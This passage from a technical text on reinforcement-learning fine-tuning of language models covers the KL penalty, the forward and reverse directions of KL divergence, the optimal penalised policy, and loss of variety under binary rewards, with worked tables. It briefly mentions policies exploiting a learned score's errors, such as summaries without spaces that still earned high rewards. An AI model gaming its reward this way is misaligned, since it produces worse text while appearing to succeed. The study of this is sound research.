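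Demonstrations can supply what the policy's own samples lack. In CoRoVA, the code-completion method, combining cross-entropy on real code with a reinforcement learning term worked better than either one alone. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, instead turned demonstrations into a reward. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on demonstrations, then ran PPO with the reward

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{pre}}(y \mid x)},$$

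where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned model and $\pi_{\text{pre}}$ the pretrained one. A response scores highly if fine-tuning made it more likely. The reward works on any prompt, so PPO can use prompts that have no demonstration.

With Mistral-7B, the average over four benchmarks rose from 29.96 after supervised fine-tuning to 32.43 after PPO. Most of the gain came from instruction following and conversation, where the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 4.6% to 13.2%. Mathematics and science scores barely changed. With Llama-3-8B, instruction-following accuracy rose from 28.4% to 41.5%, but accuracy on graduate-level science questions with written reasoning fell from 25.7% to 18.3%. Uneven results are unsurprising because the reward measures resemblance to the demonstrations, not correctness.

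### The KL penalty

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the objective on one prompt is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

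The KL penalty averages over the policy's own samples, so it grows when the policy generates text that is unlikely under the reference model. Cross-entropy averages over given text instead. If that text comes from a distribution $q$, the cross-entropy equals $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$ plus a constant, so it grows when the policy assigns the text low probability. The two regularisers are KL divergences in opposite directions; $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)$ is the *reverse* KL and $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$ is the *forward* KL.

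The direction of the KL divergence matters most when the policy stops producing a response. In the "7 × 8" example, the starting policy gives response D, "The product is 56.", a probability of 0.10. Suppose training lowers this probability and scales up those of the other three responses by the same factor.

| New probability of D | KL penalty, before multiplying by $\beta$ | Rise in cross-entropy on the starting policy's text |
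|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 0.000001 | 0.11 | 1.06 |

As D becomes rarer, the cross-entropy rises without limit, but the KL penalty never exceeds 0.105 because the policy hardly ever samples D. A KL penalty is therefore good at preventing strange text but weak at preserving rare but valid text.

A KL penalty applies only to the prompts used in reinforcement learning, while a pretraining loss applies to text that covers many other tasks. This probably explains what InstructGPT's developers found when they tried a stronger KL penalty as a simpler way to remove the alignment tax. The stronger penalty lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored performance on DROP and SQuADv2. Results were similar with GPT-3 itself as the reference model. Putting some weight on the pretraining loss restored performance on both benchmarks with little loss of reward. Qwen's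 developers had a milder problem. With their reward model, a KL penalty was enough to protect common sense and reading comprehension, though they do not claim the same for code and mathematics.

### What the penalised objective aims for

The best possible policy under a KL penalty has a simple form. Define

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

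Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r = \beta \log(\pi_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\beta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \beta\log Z - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the unique optimum is $\pi_\beta$, the reference model with each response reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

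In Zhang and colleagues' method, if the fine-tuned model is also the reference, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}\,(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_{\text{pre}})^{1/\beta}$. PPO therefore extends the change that fine-tuning made, by a large amount when $\beta$ is low.

With a binary reward, every correct response gets the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$. If the reference model's success rate is $p_0$, the optimum's is

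$$p_\beta = \frac{p_0\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p_0 + p_0\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

For $p_0 = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the factor is $e^5 \approx 148$, and the success rate is $7.42/(0.95 + 7.42) \approx 0.89$.

| Reference success rate | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |

The same coefficient can therefore be severe on a hard prompt and nearly irrelevant on an easy one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, suggests choosing a target success rate $p$ instead and computing the coefficient from it:

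$$\beta = \frac{1}{\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}}.$$

A target success rate of 90% requires $\beta = 0.23$ if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time and $\beta = 0.45$ if it succeeds half the time. Choosing $\beta$ therefore requires first estimating the reference model's success rate, $p_0$, from samples.

A continuous reward leads to a different kind of optimum. The table applies the formula to the four responses to "What is 7 × 8?", whose formality scores are 0.70, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.90.

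| Reward and $\beta$ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Correctness, 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Correctness, 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Formality, 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Formality, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Formality, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

When the reward is correctness, lowering $\beta$ removes the wrong answers and keeps the two right ones in their original ratio of three to one. When the reward is a formality score, lowering $\beta$ moves all the probability to the answer with the highest score. The highest value of a learned score may well be an error, so $\beta$ has to stay high enough to limit how much the policy depends on the score.

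GRPO complicates the choice of $\beta$ because it divides the advantages, but not the KL term, by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards. The effective KL coefficient is therefore about $\beta\sigma$. If style scores in a group differ by only a few thousandths, the penalty is hundreds of times weaker relative to the reward than it would be without this division.

### Why a binary reward cannot choose among correct policies

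Dymetman uses this optimum to explain why models trained with binary rewards lose variety. Without a KL penalty, the objective is the success rate. A policy that always gives the same correct answer scores 1, and so does one that spreads its probability over every correct answer. Infinitely many policies therefore achieve the maximum score.

One of them is a natural choice. The *filtered model* is the reference model with the wrong answers removed:

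$$\pi_{\text{filt}}(y \mid x) = \begin{cases}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)/p_0 & \text{if } y \text{ is correct,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

One could sample from it by drawing responses from the reference model until one is correct. For any policy $\pi$ that is always correct,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{filt}}) + \log\frac{1}{p_0},$$

so the filtered model is the always-correct policy closest to the reference model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\pi_\beta$ approaches it. A tiny KL penalty thus breaks the tie in favour of keeping the reference model's variety, at least if the policy can represent any distribution and training finds the optimum. Setting $\beta$ to exactly zero removes the tie-breaker.

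In practice the policy ends up somewhere short of the optimum, and then a small $\beta$ can favour the wrong compromise. For two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$,

$$J_\beta(\pi_2) - J_\beta(\pi_1) = (p_2 - p_1) - \beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2 \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_1 \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

When $\beta$ is small, a slight advantage in success rate outweighs any loss of variety. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, the first three of them correct. The reference model assigns the five outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, so the filtered model assigns them 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0. The table compares four policies. Distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability from the filtered model, and the last two columns follow from the formula for $J_\beta$.

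| Policy | Success rate | Distance | $J_\beta$, $\beta = 0.1$ | $J_\beta$, $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 1.00 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.993 |
| Always the first output | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.977 |
| Filtered model with 7% errors | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.926 |
| 88% on the third output, 2% errors | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.968 |

The filtered model is best at both values of $\beta$. If it is unattainable, the varied policy with 7% errors is the next best at $\beta = 0.1$, but at $\beta = 0.01$ that policy is the worst, below even the policy that always gives one output.

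Language models may be unable to match the filtered model exactly. A model can repeat one correct response just by raising the probability of one token at each position, but to reproduce all the correct responses in the right proportions, it needs the right probabilities at every point where those responses branch. For some verifiers, no model that writes token by token can do this.

Dymetman demonstrated the resulting collapse on a policy small enough for exact calculation. The task is to write a sequence of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The reference model succeeds about 35% of the time. The policy chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it cannot take the first into account.

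| $\beta$ | Most likely sequences after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

This policy can produce 000, 111 and 222 by copying the previous symbol, and training concentrates its probability on these sequences and then on 000 alone. The trained policy gives almost no probability to the six other correct sequences, which together have about half of the filtered model's probability. A policy of the same type can get much closer to the filtered model, but the one that minimises forward KL is correct only 39% of the time, so it misses most of the possible gain in accuracy.

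A large language model can look back at its first token, so the example exaggerates the limitation. But when Dymetman let the policy use both earlier symbols, which makes the filtered model reachable, training with a small $\beta$ still collapsed, because the steep early gradient towards correctness first led the policy to a single answer. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse, which suggests lowering $\beta$ gradually. The argument that larger models collapse in the same way is qualitative, and Dymetman presents it as a prediction, not a proof.

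### Aiming at the filtered model directly

The filtered model can't replace the reference model in a reverse-KL objective, because $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{filt}})$ is infinite for any policy that ever makes a mistake. The forward KL is finite, and minimising it is equivalent to cross-entropy training on the reference model's correct responses. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, used a family of divergences between the two. Their method, α-DPG, is a policy gradient with a leave-one-out baseline and the reward

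$$R(x,y) = \min\left(\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{filt}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,\; 10\right).$$

Values of $\alpha$ near 0 give the forward KL and values near 1 approach the reverse KL. The table shows the reward for a correct response that the policy produces four times too rarely, one that it produces four times too often, and a wrong response.

| $\alpha$ | Correct, too rare | Correct, too common | Wrong |
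|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3 | −0.75 | −1 |
| 0.25 | +1.83 | −0.65 | −1 |
| 0.999 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1 |

At 0.999, the reward is almost the ordinary binary reward minus 1. Lower values make the reward continuous and higher for neglected correct answers, even though the verifier still returns only pass or fail. Computing the filtered model's probabilities requires the reference model's success rate on each prompt, which the method estimates from existing rollouts.

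Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. They trained on about 10,000 problems and tested on another 200. GRPO without a KL penalty had a much higher pass@1 than the starting model, but the starting model overtook it by pass@16. On one problem, all 16 proofs sampled from the GRPO model were identical. The policy trained with $\alpha = 0.25$ had the best pass@256 of any method and still clearly improved pass@1. Policies trained with $\alpha$ at 0.995 or above matched the pass@1 of ordinary reinforcement learning.

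GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.1 also improved pass@1 while largely preserving pass@256. With either that penalty or $\alpha = 0.25$, only three problems became unsolvable within the 256 attempts. The experiment supports Dymetman's account of what happens at low $\beta$, but also shows that an ordinary KL penalty can preserve variety if it is strong enough. The α-DPG policy did better than GRPO with this penalty on both pass@1 and pass@256. These results come from one model and one task. α-DPG is also unstable at low $\alpha$ without the cap on the reward.

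### Whether to drop the penalty

DAPO and Dr. GRPO both omit the KL penalty. The DAPO paper argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started. The Dr. GRPO paper argues that a reward model is reliable only on text like its training data, which is a reason to stay close to the reference model. This reason doesn't apply when a program checks the answers, because the program works equally well on any text.

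Experiments with binary rewards mostly support dropping the KL penalty when the goal is to maximise pass@1. *Echo Chamber* (2025) trained 150-million-parameter models on mathematics using PPO and found that coefficients of 0 and 0.001 gave similar performance. This follows from the formula for the optimum, since a coefficient of 0.001 allows the odds of a correct answer to rise by a factor of $e^{1000}$, which is effectively no restriction. MaxRL also made large gains in both pass@1 and pass@k without a KL penalty, so there are other ways to preserve variety. In the Lean experiment, however, training without a penalty gave a lower pass@256 than training with a much stronger one.

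The case for keeping the penalty is stronger with learned scores. InstructGPT's developers found that KL coefficients of around 0.01 to 0.02 worked best, and that 0 and 2 both gave poor results. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports that PPO reached a higher final reward as the coefficient fell from 0.3 to 0.05, as the formula implies. A higher reward is not evidence of better text, however, since the summaries without spaces in Huang and colleagues' runs also had high rewards. The penalty does not guarantee stability either. In the alignment-tax experiments, some PPO runs failed even though they started from a supervised model and used a KL penalty, and the researchers had to search for suitable settings.

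*ProRL* kept the KL penalty with mostly checkable rewards, so the type of reward does not by itself determine whether to keep it. The paper argues that the case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to base models, which have to change a great deal. *ProRL* started from a model that could already write coherent reasoning, and found that the penalty helped keep entropy up and training stable over thousands of steps. But starting from a supervised model does not necessarily make the penalty necessary. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) ran GRPO after supervised fine-tuning with a KL coefficient of 0.

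To stop the penalty from eventually blocking progress, ProRL periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. If the policy reached the optimum before each replacement, then after $n$ rounds it would be

$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{n\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which is the optimum for a single round with a coefficient of $\beta/n$. The penalty then limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can go. With a reliable verifier, this is a gradual approach to the filtered model, similar to the warm start that reduced collapse in Dymetman's small example. With a style classifier, ten rounds at $\beta = 0.2$ have the same target as one round at 0.02, so the resets would gradually remove the protection against exploiting the classifier's errors.
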